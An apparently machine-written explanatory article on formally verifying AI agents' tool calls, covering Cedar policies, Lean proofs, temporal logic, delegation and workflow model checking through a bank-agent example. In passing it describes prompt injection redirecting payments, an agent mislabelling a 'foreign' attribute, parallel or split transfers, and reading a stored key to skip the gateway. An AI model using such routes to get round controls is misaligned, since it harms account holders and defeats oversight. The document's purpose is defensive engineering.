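# Formal verification of AI agents: access policies, tool use and behaviour

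## Access rules, behaviour rules and what it means to verify them

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a precisely stated property. Chip makers, aircraft manufacturers and developers of cryptographic software have relied on it for decades, but its application to AI agents is recent. An agent here is a large language model that repeatedly picks an action and reads the outcome until the task is complete. Agents read mailboxes, edit records and move money, and nobody can yet prove much about which actions the model will choose. Most researchers therefore leave the model as it is and apply proof to the software around it, at the point where the model's choice becomes an action.

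Work on authorization concerns whether a caller may perform a particular action on a particular resource, and each request is judged singly. Work on behaviour concerns a whole run, including whether the agent did things in the required order, kept a total under its limit, obtained consent first and kept private data from outsiders. In both cases, someone writes the rules in a formal language, and a set of these rules is called a policy. The two lines of work share many techniques, and some commercial products include both, but the two kinds of rule need different tools.

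### From a tool call to a trajectory

An agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that a developer makes available to it, such as a database query, a web search or a payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. The host, which is the program that runs the model, gives the model a list of tool definitions. The model outputs a structured request that names one function and supplies its arguments. The host executes the function and returns the result to the model, where it can influence the next request. The model only produces text, and ordinary software either executes the request or blocks it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) builds on the same observation that reasoning steps have external effects only through the tool calls they lead to.

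A well-formed call can still be forbidden. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a policy runtime for agents that handle orders and refunds. In that setting, whether a call is allowed may depend on the state of the company's database, earlier actions, a prior authorization, or whether the agent has already attempted the operation.

The software between the model's text and the tool can check each call before executing it. The point where this check happens is called a gateway, and the program that evaluates the policy there and returns "allow" or "deny" is called a policy engine. Surapani and colleagues distinguish six places for such a check: beside the model, in the program that orchestrates the agent, in a wrapper around each tool, at the server in front of the tools, in the operating system's sandbox, and in the service that owns the resource. A check nearer the model has more information about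 the task but is easier to bypass than one nearer the resource. For example, a bank's payment service can refuse any transfer, but the request it receives contains an account number, an amount and a credential, not the email in which the agent found the account number. Wherever the check is placed, it has to cover every call, a requirement that security engineers call complete mediation.

A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's calls and their results in one run, written as a finite sequence τ = (e₁, …, eₙ). Designers choose what each event eᵢ contains. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), an event contains the operation, its actual arguments, the resources involved, the observed effects and references to where the data came from. All of this comes from a trusted recorder rather than the agent's own account of its work.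 *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) also includes the messages between user and agent. Its monitors neither observe nor constrain the model's internal reasoning.

### Four rules for a bank agent

Take a bank whose support agent answers customers' messages. It has three tools. One reads an account balance, one asks an employee to approve a payee and returns yes or no, and one transfers money. The bank sets four rules:

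- **Rule A.** Only an agent in the role "payments" may transfer, and at most $5,000 per call.
- **Rule B.** Transfers may total at most $5,000 within any hour.
- **Rule C.** A transfer needs prior approval for the same payee.
- **Rule D.** The payee must not come from untrusted text, such as a customer's message.

Rule A is an access rule. A policy engine can decide it from a single request by comparing the caller's role and the amount with two fixed values. The same request gets the same answer whatever happened earlier in the run.

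Rules B, C and D are behaviour rules, and a check that reads only the current request cannot decide them. For each rule, two trajectories can end in an identical request even though one obeys the rule and the other breaks it. The check must return the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. For rule B, suppose the request is to transfer $3,000. The transfer obeys the rule if the agent has moved nothing in the past hour, but breaks it if the agent moved another $3,000 forty minutes ago. For rule C, the employee has approved this payee in one trajectory and only some other payee in the other. For rule D, the account number comes from the bank's own payee records in one trajectory and appears only in a customer's message in the other.

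Kekatos and colleagues describe two runs of this last sort from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read. In both runs, the agent reads the inbox, fetches the transaction history and sends money. In the legitimate run the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history, while in the attacked run it goes to a number that appears only in an email. The two numbers differ, but neither contains any information about where it came from.

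A memoryless engine can still enforce a rule about past actions if the request includes the relevant history. For example, the host can add up the past hour's transfers and attach the total to the request, and the engine compares that total with the limit. This works, but the component that computes the total then has to be verified. Kekatos and colleagues similarly concede that a rule engine with memory can encode the same checks, but in code that developers have to rewrite and audit for each application. AWS's *Temporal policies* also separates rules about the current request from rules about history in Amazon's own products. The policy language Cedar considers only the current request, and its extension Dogwood adds conditions on the session's history.

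Rule B implies the amount limit in rule A. A bank would still keep both, because rule A doesn't depend on earlier calls and so works even when the record of them is lost.

Human approvers have the same limitation. Hossain and colleagues call a violation local if the proposed call and its arguments reveal it, and cumulative if only earlier events do. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's proposed actions, with 20 people for each of four displays. People who saw only a short description of the next action approved 66 of 120 forbidden requests. The number was 52 with the exact arguments, 39 with the user's original restriction and a full log, and 29 with a display that linked the pending action to the relevant earlier events. The adjusted difference between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points, which is compatible with no effect. The log was also shown together with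 the user's restriction, so the study did not isolate the effect of the history. At the bank, rule C can therefore hold in every run even if employees approve payees they should have refused.

### What it is for a trajectory to satisfy a formula

Temporal logic is logic with operators that place a statement in time. According to *Tempus fugit* (2026), a paper about a game that teaches it, Amir Pnueli introduced the linear form, LTL, to verify programs. The original version concerns infinite sequences. The finite version suits agents better because an agent's plan is a finite sequence of actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adopts it for the same reason.

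Whether a formula holds depends on the position i in the trajectory:

- A basic statement holds at i if event i has the stated feature. For example, approved(p) holds at i if event i is an approval request for payee p that returned yes.
- □φ, "always φ", holds at i if φ holds at i and at every later position up to n.
- ◆φ, "once φ", holds at i if φ holds at i or at some earlier position.
- φ S ψ, "φ since ψ", holds at i if ψ holds at some position j no later than i, and φ holds at every position after j up to and including i.

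"And", "or", "not" and "if … then" have their usual meaning at each position. The trajectory satisfies the formula, τ ⊨ φ, if the formula holds at position 1. Rule C then becomes:

□ ∀p ( transfer(p) → ◆ approved(p) )

In words, at every step of the run and for every payee p, if the step is a transfer to p, then an employee approved p at that step or an earlier one. Kekatos and colleagues use the same template for deletions, payments and other risky actions.

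Suppose a run consists of a balance check, an approval for Smith, a transfer to Smith and a transfer to Jones. The condition holds trivially at the first two positions because neither is a transfer. At the third, the approval for Smith satisfies it. At the fourth, it fails for p = Jones, and no later event can repair the failure. Rule C is therefore a safety property, meaning that any violation already shows in a finite beginning of the run. Rules A, B and D are safety properties too, so a gateway can enforce them by refusing the call that would complete a violation. *Sapien* (2026) uses this idea to define a permitted call as one that, added to the history, gives a valid beginning of some sequence that the policy admits. "Every customer who reports a lost card eventually gets a reply" is not a safety property. A silent agent may still reply later, so there is never a call to refuse.

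The formula also exposes something that the English sentence hides. One approval of Smith covers any number of transfers to Smith, of any size, for the rest of the run. If the bank wants a fresh approval for each transfer, it needs a stricter formula, in which ● means "at the previous step":

□ ∀p ( transfer(p) → ● ( ¬transfer(p) S approved(p) ) )

That is, an employee has approved p and no transfer to p has taken place since. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a worked example of this kind of rule for a funds-transfer agent. Both formulas are reasonable readings of "a transfer needs prior approval", and computation cannot determine which one the bank intended.

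Strictly speaking, ∀p is not part of LTL, whose basic statements contain no variables. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds variables that range over data values, and time windows such as "within the past 24 hours". Rule B needs both a time window and an operator that sums amounts.

Rule D is harder to check. Kekatos and colleagues replace it with a condition that their monitor can check, namely that the payee appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in structured account data. This condition only approximates the rule. If a fraudulent message names an account that also occurs in the bank's records, the condition holds even though the agent copied the number from the message. To check the original rule, a system has to label each piece of data with its origin and track the labels through the run, which is called information flow control.

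### Proof, monitoring and testing

Static verification covers all possible executions before the agent runs. *Tether* (2026) does this for policies that depend on history. The user states a property, for instance that secret data never enters the agent's context, and the system turns it into a theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The proof uses induction on the number of calls. It shows that the property holds before any call and that every call the policy allows preserves it, so the property holds for runs of any length. A language model drafts the proof, which is safe because Lean rejects faulty proofs.

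For access rules the usual instrument is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can make a formula about numbers, strings and sets true. Say that a colleague adds a line to the bank's policy that lets supervisors transfer as well, and forgets the limit. An engineer asks the solver for a request that the policy permits and whose amount exceeds $5,000. It returns one: role "supervisor", amount $5,001. Once the colleague has mended the line, the solver reports that no such request exists, and this covers every role and every amount. A thousand test transfers by the payments agent would have passed before and after. (On some kinds of formula a solver runs out of time and gives no answer.)

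A runtime monitor checks one trajectory, either as it unfolds or afterwards from a log. Its verdict can be exact for that run but doesn't apply to the next. However, if a monitor sits in the gateway and blocks each call that would break the rule, every run it guards will follow the rule. Researchers can therefore prove something about all executions by proving the monitor correct. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), for example, argues by induction that the system stays in a safe state, because the starting state satisfies the safety axioms and the gateway accepts an action only after the SMT solver Z3 has found it consistent with them.

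Testing measures a rate over a sample of runs. When Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor behind their approval display, it detected 89.2% of 120 violating checkpoints. When used as a gate, it cut the unsafe effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. Such results don't guarantee anything about the next case, but they reflect the real tools and the gaps in the record, which a proof covers only if someone has modelled them.

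A checker is sound if, under the stated assumptions, the rule holds whenever the checker reports that it does. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gateway that denies every call is sound. The guarantee also depends heavily on the assumptions. The proof in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* assumes that real execution matches the verified logic and has no side effects that the logic omits. That assumption fails if the bank's transfer tool retries after a timeout and pays twice, because the trajectory shows only one transfer.

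A proof's trusted base is everything that has to work correctly for the proof to apply to the running system. *Containment Verification* (2026) lists its trusted base in full: the policy at the boundary, the definitions that connect concrete events to the abstract model, the assumption that every external effect passes through the modelled interface, the verifier and compiler of the programming language Dafny, and a small amount of connecting code. The AI model, its prompts and its training are not on the list, so the proof does not depend on how the model behaves.

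For behaviour rules, the trusted base also includes the record of events. Kekatos and colleagues show that an attacker can write into that record by planting text that the monitor treats as a directory entry. The order of events also matters. Agents issue parallel calls, and a rule that works when calls run one at a time can fail when they run at the same time (InfoQ, 2026). Two simultaneous transfers of $3,000 may each pass rule B if neither is on record when the engine checks the other.

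### Nine objects of verification

"Verified agent" can mean several things, depending on what somebody verified.

| Object | Question | In the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | Does the program decide as the policy language's definition prescribes? | It denies $5,001 when the limit is $5,000 |
| Policy | Do the rules together permit only what their owner intends? | No added line lets a supervisor exceed the limit |
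| Delegation of authority | Does authority never grow as one party passes it to another? | A helper agent that reads balances cannot transfer |
| Workflow | Does every path through the program around the model obey the rule? | Every path to a transfer runs through the approval step |
| Trajectory | Did this run satisfy the formula? | This morning's run satisfied rule C |
| Flow of data | Can data with a given label reach a forbidden destination? | No account number from a message becomes a payee |
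| Translation from prose | Does the formula mean what the written rule means? | "Within any hour" is a sliding window |
| Tool | Does the tool do what its description states and nothing more? | One call pays once |
| Model | Does the network itself propose only permitted calls? | It never proposes an unapproved transfer |

Verifying one of these objects does not verify another. A correct engine will enforce a mistaken policy exactly as written. Dantas and colleagues single out translation as a source of false assurance, because language models that turn prose into formal rules often produce valid syntax with the wrong meaning, and every later check then applies to the wrong rule. Even a modest extension can make an existing analysis inapplicable. InfoQ reports that Cedar's automated analysis does not cover policies with Dogwood's conditions on history.

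*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys families of mechanisms and notes what each one's guarantee depends on. For written rules, it depends on how faithfully they express the requirement; for delegated credentials, on how their scope was chosen; for checks on tool calls, on what the tools actually do; and for data labels, on how accurate they are. Each of these is a different object in the table.

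Suppose the bank has proved that its policy allows no trajectory in which money goes to an unapproved payee. To conclude that no such payment will leave an account, it also needs to know that the formula matches the written rule, the engine correctly implements the policy language, the record of approvals is complete and authentic, every route to the payment service passes through a gateway, and the transfer tool sends the money to the payee named in the call. It does not need any result about the model.

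## Proofs about authorization engines, policies and delegation

Rule A depends only on the current request, so it is the easiest of the bank's four rules to reason about mathematically. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), probably has the fullest set of proofs about rules of this kind. Its designers intended it for ordinary applications such as photo sharing and online banking, and the proofs apply to an AI agent as they would to any other caller.

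### Rule A in Cedar

A Cedar request has four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action (which operation), the resource (what the operation applies to) and the context (a record of further facts, such as the time). Alongside the request, the engine reads an entity store, which holds the attributes of callers and resources and the groups they belong to. In the examples in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the arguments of a tool call sit in the context under the name `input`. Following that convention, and with amounts in whole dollars, rule A becomes:

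```
permit (
  principal in Role::"payments",
  action == Action::"transfer",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount <= 5000 };
```

This policy matches a request if the caller belongs to the role, the action is a transfer and the amount is at most 5,000. The engine described in *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) allows a request if at least one matching policy is a permit and none is a forbid. It denies all other requests, so the word "only" in rule A needs no code.

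The bank could also state the limit as a prohibition:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"transfer", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 5000 };
```

This protects the bank from the mistake described earlier, where a colleague lets supervisors make transfers but forgets the limit. A forbid rule overrides every permit rule, including any added later.

It also introduces a new way to fail, because the engine ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation, for example by reading an argument that the call does not contain. Ignoring a forbid can let a call through, whereas ignoring a permit can only lead to a denial. If the transfer tool treats a missing amount as "the whole balance", a supervisor's agent that leaves out the amount gets past the limit.

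Cedar has an optional validator that can catch this before deployment. The bank supplies a schema that lists the types of callers and resources and, for each action, the data a request must or may contain. The validator type-checks each policy against every combination of action, caller type and resource type that the schema allows. If the schema marks the amount as optional, the validator rejects the prohibition above because the policy reads the amount without first checking that it is present.

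### What the Lean proofs establish

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe how they wrote an executable model of the engine and the validator in Lean and proved seven properties of it:

- Forbid overrides permit: if any forbid policy matches, the engine denies the request.
- Default deny: if no permit policy matches, the engine denies the request.
- Explicit allow: if the engine allows a request, some permit policy matched it.
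- Order independence: neither the order of the policies nor duplicates among them change the decision.
- Sound slicing: if the engine evaluates only the policies that its index selects as relevant, it reaches the same decision as it would with all of them.
- Validation soundness: a policy that the validator accepts never causes a type error, provided that the request and the data fit the schema.
- Termination: every function in the model finishes.

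Default deny and explicit allow are contrapositives of each other, so they make the same claim. All seven hold for any set of policies, so they are about the engine, the first object in the earlier table, and not about the bank's own policy or the $5,000 figure.

An engine with many policies can save time by slicing, which means looking up only the policies whose named caller and resource fit the request. In tests by Cutler and colleagues, slicing made decisions 10 to 18 times faster on average for one way of writing the policies. But if the lookup missed a forbid policy, the engine could allow a request it should have denied, without an error message.

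Proving validation soundness took the most work. Proofs about the validator make up 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof, while those about the evaluator and authorizer total only 347. The team found four bugs in the validator during this work. Lean accepts a recursive function only with a proof that it terminates, and while attempting that proof, the team discovered that the validator could run forever on certain inputs. Their random tests had missed this bug because they were extremely unlikely to generate such an input. The team found the other three bugs while proving soundness.

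### From the model to the code that runs

In production, AWS runs about 15,700 lines of Rust rather than the Lean model, which has fewer than 1,700 lines. Disselkoen and colleagues considered deploying code generated from Lean, but judged that it would be hard to debug and that few programmers know the language. They also considered verifying the Rust code directly, but found the available tools too limited. No proof therefore shows that the Rust code matches the model, so the team compares the two by differential random testing.

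A generator creates a schema, then entity data that fit it, then policies and requests that refer to those data. If it created these independently, most policies would refer to things that don't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise error handling. Both programs process each input, and any disagreement is a bug in one of them. The tests run daily for six hours per property, and most properties get millions of inputs.

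By the time of the paper, comparing the Rust program with the model had exposed ten bugs. Tests of other properties, such as whether a policy stays the same after being printed and parsed again, had exposed eleven more. In one case the Rust program accepted octal numbers in internet addresses, which the model did not allow. In another the fault was in the model, which rejected a valid address. The two programs also measured the length of a string differently, and the developers eventually removed string length from the language because it confused users.

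Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. In one, the Rust evaluator implemented the `in` operator incorrectly, and the generator never produced an input that exposed the error. Rule A relies on this operator to determine whether a caller belongs to the role "payments". The developers fixed the bug before they released Cedar as open source, but no proof about the Lean model could have revealed it. Cedar's decision logic has a proof, but the only evidence that the production engine follows that logic comes from tests, which depend on the quality of the generator. At one stage, more than a third of the conditions that the main generator produced were just "true" or "false", and the team had to write another generator.

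### Comparing two versions of rule A

The bank also needs to check the policy itself. Suppose it wants to be stricter about foreign payments, and an engineer replaces the `when` line of rule A with an exception:

```
unless { context.input.amount > 5000 && context.input.foreign };
```

The engineer seems to have added a restriction. To check, the bank asks whether the new version allows any request the old one denied.

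1. The analysis turns each version into a formula. Write p for "the caller is in the role", t for "the action is a transfer", a for the amount and f for "the payment is foreign". The old version allows a request when p ∧ t ∧ a ≤ 5000. The new one allows it when p ∧ t ∧ ¬(a > 5000 ∧ f).
2. It combines them into a formula that is true of exactly the requests in question, New ∧ ¬Old. This simplifies to p ∧ t ∧ a > 5000 ∧ ¬f.
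3. An SMT solver searches for values that make the formula true. It finds some, for example a = 5001 with f false.
4. The analysis translates these values back into a request that the engineer can read: a payments agent makes a domestic transfer of $5,001.

The extra condition widened the permission because it narrowed the exception. AWS shows the same mistake in a discount rule for an online shop, where a change that seems to tighten the rule makes it possible to order 73 limited-edition items.

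The bank can also ask the reverse question, whether the old version allowed anything that the new one denies. Old ∧ ¬New requires an amount that is both at most 5,000 and above 5,000. The solver reports that no such values exist, and the new version is therefore strictly more permissive. What the engineer probably meant was an exception for any amount above 5,000 and for foreign payments above, say, 1,000:

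```
unless { context.input.amount > 5000 ||
         (context.input.foreign && context.input.amount > 1000) };
```

Now the solver finds nothing for New ∧ ¬Old, but it can return a foreign transfer of $1,001 for Old ∧ ¬New. The command-line tool in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* would label this change "less permissive". The tool labels two versions "equivalent" if neither search succeeds and "incomparable" if both do. In AWS's example, a developer splits a photo-sharing policy into three shorter ones. The comparison shows that the new policies, which look equivalent to the old one, lock owners out of their own private photos.

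The letter p represents whether the caller is in a role, which depends on the entity store, and the solver can construct any entity store it needs. Without further constraints, it could place team A inside team B and team B inside team A, and report a counterexample that can never occur. A general constraint that no group contains itself would rule this out but could leave the solver unable to reach an answer. Cutler and colleagues instead apply the constraint only to the entities that the policies under analysis can refer to, which in rule A include the caller and the role. This list is finite, and the resulting formulas belong to a class for which a solver can always decide whether a solution exists.

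### A proof of the analysis itself

A mistake in the translation to formulas would make every answer unreliable. In 2024, Cutler and colleagues proved the translation correct only on paper and only for the core of the language. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports a complete proof in Lean that covers the full language and five analyses built on the translation. One of them, `verifyImplies(C1, C2)`, checks whether policies C2 allow everything that policies C1 allow. Running it with the new version of rule A as C1 and the old one as C2 answers the bank's question.

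The central theorem states that evaluating a policy directly on a request gives the same result as translating the policy into a formula and filling in the request's values. Torlak splits this into two simpler claims. The first is that if all values are already filled in, the translation produces the policy's actual result. The second is that the order of filling in values and translating doesn't matter. The theorem follows from these claims in four lines of Lean. An earlier attempt in Dafny, without this split, had grown to about 8,000 lines for part of the language and was hard to maintain.

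Torlak then proves each analysis sound and complete. Soundness means that if the analysis finds no counterexample, none exists. Completeness means that any counterexample it returns is real and has a well-formed entity store. Both theorems assume that the solver is correct, because it is part of the trusted base. Cedar's documentation of the correctness theorem adds the condition that the entity store has no dangling references, so every entity that the request, the policy or the store refers to must have an entry in the store.

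The proofs took 505 hours of work and run to nearly 22,000 lines, for a model of about 2,200 lines. Once the foundation existed, modelling and proving the five analyses took one working day. As with the engine, AWS runs a Rust port in production and tests it daily against the Lean version. On eight example applications, the median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve. The analysis flagged possible mistakes in three of the applications, such as a policy that had no effect because another already covered it.

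Completeness is unusual. AWS has long used a similar tool, Zelkova, to analyse its cloud customers' permissions. According to Torlak, Zelkova runs a billion times a day. Its translation is sound but not complete, so a reported problem may be a false alarm.

This precision is possible partly because Cedar has no general loops, so each policy corresponds to a formula of fixed size. In a general-purpose language, an analyst may not know how often a loop will run or whether it will stop.

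Cedar also keeps no memory between requests, so the solver looks for one request and one entity store. For Rule B, the hourly total, it would have to look for a sequence of transfers of any length, and a proof would need induction over the sequence, as in *Tether*. If the host instead attaches the total to each request, the solver can show that the policy compares the total with the right limit, but not that the host added it up correctly.

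### Delegation from user to agent to sub-agent

An agent usually acts for someone else. Suppose an employee who may transfer up to $5,000 asks the payments agent to settle one supplier's invoices, at most $1,000 each. The agent asks a helper agent to do part of the work. The helper should never have more authority than the agent, nor the agent more than the employee. Security researchers call this narrowing "attenuation".

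The basic argument for attenuation is short. Let E be the set of requests that the employee may make, and let Sᵢ be the set covered by the i-th delegation. The last agent in a chain of n delegations may make only the requests in

E ∩ S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

Each further delegation intersects this with one more set, which can remove requests but never add any. If the payments agent tries to let its helper transfer $4,000, the helper can still transfer at most $1,000, because S₁ remains in the intersection.

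It is harder to make a real authorization system compute this while people, agents and permissions change. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) builds on relation-based access control, which stores permissions as a graph. Each edge links an object to a subject through a named relation, for example "account 17, owner, Smith". A permission check follows the edges and tests whether the caller is in the set they lead to. Ibrahim and Li add delegations and their scopes as further relations. An edge can carry a condition, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware", which the engine evaluates at every check. Agents have their own identities and may act only under a delegation, so an auditor can distinguish an employee's transfers from an agent's.

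Companies already have rules about who may see which account and will not want to rewrite them for agents, so Ibrahim and Li define an operator that overlays delegation rules on the existing ones. An agent's request must pass both sets of rules, which corresponds to the intersection above. Ibrahim and Li prove that the overlay preserves the existing authorization and that its decisions about agents are sound, and they measure the added running time on large synthetic models. The proofs concern the relational model. The implementation relies on OpenFGA, an open-source engine for such graphs, to evaluate the relations correctly and to reject graphs that contain cycles.

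Attenuation limits each request, but not what several agents do together. If the payments agent creates ten helpers and each pays a $1,000 invoice, every transfer is within the delegated scope, but together they take $10,000 from the account.

### The protocols that carry the authority

In practice, an agent often receives its permissions in a token issued under OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user authorize an application without sharing a password. The token lists scopes, such as "read balances", and the service that holds the data checks them. Ibrahim and Li argue that this suits agents poorly because a token's contents cannot change after it is issued and a chain of agents needs several nested tokens. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, nevertheless requires a revised version, OAuth 2.1, which they say handles delegation and scopes the same way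 as OAuth 2.0.

*ETDI* (2025), a design for signed tool definitions in MCP, describes one route a token can take. The program that hosts the agent obtains the token for the user and sends it with the call to an MCP server. The server forwards it to the tool, which checks it. Whether an attacker could steal the token along the way, or trick an honest party into using it in the wrong place, depends on the whole exchange of messages, which neither Cedar's theorems nor the intersection argument covers.

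Protocol researchers study such questions by modelling the honest parties and the attacker and proving that no exchange between them leads to a breach. Fett, Küsters and Schmitz published a formal security analysis of OAuth 2.0 in 2016. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) cites it together with later analyses of OpenID Connect, which adds login to OAuth, and of a variant for financial services. These results don't automatically extend to MCP, since a proof covers only the messages and parties in its model. No comparable proof appears to exist for MCP's authorization specification, dated 28 July 2026. Formal work has begun on payment protocols made for agents, and *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) cites one such paper, *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*.

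### Cryptographic evidence for a single call

When the bank's agent sends an instruction to another company's payment service, the service can verify the agent's token but not whether the transfer complied with rule A, because it cannot observe the bank's gateway making that decision. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) proposes that the agent attach a zero-knowledge proof of compliance to the request. This is a cryptographic method that convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

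The public part of the statement contains the agent's identifier, a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of the request, a fingerprint of the context, the identifier of a specific version of the policy, a number used only once, and a time. The private part contains the agent's secret key, its confidential attributes and the full request and context. The proof shows that the agent knows private data for which four conditions hold together:

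BindPrincipal ∧ BindRequest ∧ BindContext ∧ SatisfyPolicy

In words, the key belongs to the stated agent, the two fingerprints match the actual request and context, and the policy returns "allow" for that agent, request and context. The payment service could confirm that a $3,000 transfer satisfied version 7 of the bank's policy without learning the agent's role or spending limit.

Each condition blocks a particular abuse. Without BindPrincipal, another agent could reuse the evidence, and without BindRequest, an agent could submit evidence for a $10 transfer with a request to transfer $5,000. The verifier also has to remember which one-time numbers it has seen, to stop an agent from sending the same valid evidence twice. That check is modeled separately.

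Software produces a zero-knowledge proof for one request at run time, whereas Torlak's theorems cover all requests in advance. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández present their scheme as a hypothesis with "candidate" security properties and a working prototype, and they do not claim a theorem about the scheme as a whole. The prototype simplifies the agent's identifier and does not yet implement the fingerprint of the context. It therefore makes the idea plausible for identity and request, but rules that depend on context, such as the current risk level, still lack cryptographic backing.

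They also point out that their scheme does not show that the tool carried out the action the agent requested. The evidence concerns only the request, and something may change between the check and the execution. A verifier would need separate evidence of what the tool did.

### Are unsafe tool calls an authorization problem?

In *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), Uchi Uchibeke of the authorization vendor APort describes the unsafe tool calls of today's agents as a failure of authorization and "not an alignment problem". Alignment here means training a model to behave as intended. Uchibeke argues that training makes bad behaviour less likely but guarantees nothing about the next output. He also argues that evaluating finished runs comes too late to stop a payment, and that a sandbox limits damage to the machine but doesn't account for spending limits or approved recipients. He concludes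 that agents need a deterministic check before each call.

AWS makes a more modest version of the same argument. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor, because a planted instruction can override its system prompt or training. Checks spread across many tools' code are more robust than prompts or training but hard to audit, and people tire of approving every action. AWS places authorization outside the agent as one layer of defence and still sees a role for human approval.

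Uchibeke's system, the Open Agent Passport, intercepts each call and compares it with a signed list of the agent's capabilities and limits. He states five properties, including that the check is deterministic, denies a call when something is missing, and cannot be bypassed, and he sketches a proof that the algorithm has them. Two assumptions limit what the sketch shows. The first is that the agent framework correctly calls the check before each tool, which already assumes most of the property that the check cannot be bypassed. The second is that the rules use no external state, yet the example passport contains a daily cap of $25,000 and a limit on calls per minute. Both need a running count, which some other component has to keep correctly.

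The experimental evidence comes from a public contest with a $5,000 bounty. Under a permissive policy, attackers who tried to talk the model into forbidden actions succeeded 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group of attackers failed in all 879 attempts. This supports Uchibeke's point that persuading a model doesn't get an attacker past a fixed rule. But the result depends on what the restrictive policy prohibited, and it would be more informative alongside the share of legitimate tasks that agents could still complete.

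The main objection is that a harmful sequence can consist entirely of permitted calls, like the transfers that each satisfy rule A but together break rule B. Similarly, an agent that emails a customer's balance to a stranger may have permission both to read the balance and to send the email. Hossain and colleagues built their study of approvals around such cases. Uchibeke says his system does not defend against harmful side effects of actions within the authorized scope, or against attacks through the content of a message.

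A defender of his position could fairly call rules about sequences authorization too, if the engine has access to the history, and temporal extensions of policy languages work this way. But this approach loses some of the appeal of authorization, because the automatic comparison of two policies relied on the absence of history. Some harm also remains under any rule. A payments agent must be allowed to make payments to be useful, and some transfers that satisfy rules A to D will settle real invoices while others will pay for goods that never arrived. Choosing between them takes judgement, so the model's training and human attention still matter. The claim "not an alignment problem" is therefore too strong, although authorization can limit the harm from a bad choice.

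### Where the guarantees can fail

All of these proofs take the attributes in a request as given. AWS points out that a caller's role comes from a signed token, which the model cannot alter, while the arguments come from the model's own output. The agent can safely supply the amount, because the tool will transfer the same amount that the engine checked. But if the agent supplies the attribute `foreign` in the revised rule A and the transfer tool works out the destination from the account number, the agent can write "false" next to a foreign account and avoid the stricter limit. The analysis will not reveal this problem, because the solver treats `foreign` only as a value that is true or false. The bank's own software has to derive the attribute from the account number.

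Missing data can be as harmful as false data. Suppose the bank forbids transfers by any agent in the group "suspended". If the host's copy of the entity store is an hour old and omits this morning's suspension, the forbid rule doesn't match and the engine allows the transfer, which is the correct decision for the data it received.

Analysis can compare a policy with another policy or with a written property, and it can find conditions that no request satisfies, such as a customer being in both the gold and platinum tiers. But it cannot determine what the bank intended. If the board decided on $500 and the engineer typed 5000 in every version, no comparison will reveal the error. The same problem arises when a language model drafts the policy from a written rule. Cedar's checks reject contradictory conditions and references to tools that don't exist, but they accept a plausible wrong number.

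Finally, the engine can only deny calls that reach it. AWS states that its policies apply to traffic that passes through its gateway. Whether all traffic goes through the gateway depends on network settings and on who holds which credentials, and Cedar's theorems cover neither. If the payments agent can also run shell commands, and the payment service's key is in a file on the same machine, the agent can read the key and send the money without calling the engine.

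## Checking workflows and tool contracts before the agent runs

Rule C requires an employee's approval before a transfer, so analysing requests one at a time can't establish that the bank's agent obeys it. But many developers write a program that fixes which steps may follow which, and the model only carries out the steps and chooses between branches. Before such an agent serves its first customer, a checker can examine every order of steps that the program allows.

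### The bank's workflow as a graph

Such a program is a directed graph. Each node is a step, for example a model call, a tool call or a human decision, and each edge is a permitted transition. Suppose the bank's support agent has this workflow:

```
start    → read
read     → route
route    → balance, ask, transfer
balance  → reply
ask      → approved, reply
approved → transfer
transfer → reply
reply    → read, end
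```

The model reads a customer's message in `read` and decides what to do in `route`. In `ask`, an employee either approves the payee, which leads to `approved`, or rejects the payee, which leads to `reply`. After replying, the agent takes the next message or stops. A developer added the edge from `route` to `transfer` as a shortcut for customers who repeat last month's payment.

The loop back to `read` gives the graph infinitely many paths, so a checker can't try them one at a time. Model checking gets around this by remembering only what the rule needs. For rule C, that is whether an approval has occurred. An automaton, a small machine that reads events and changes state, can keep track of it:

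- In the state "waiting", where it starts, `approved` moves it to "open" and `transfer` moves it to "violated". Other events change nothing.
- In "open" and in "violated", it stays where it is.

The checker then explores pairs of a node and an automaton state, which together form the product of the graph and the automaton.

1. It begins at (start, waiting) and follows the edges to (read, waiting) and (route, waiting).
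2. From there it reaches (balance, waiting), (ask, waiting) and (transfer, violated).
3. The last pair breaks the rule, so the checker retraces its steps and prints the counterexample: start → read → route → transfer.

The developer deletes the shortcut and runs the checker again. This time it finds 15 reachable pairs in total, none of which contains "violated". Those 15 pairs cover every path through the workflow, however many messages the agent handles.

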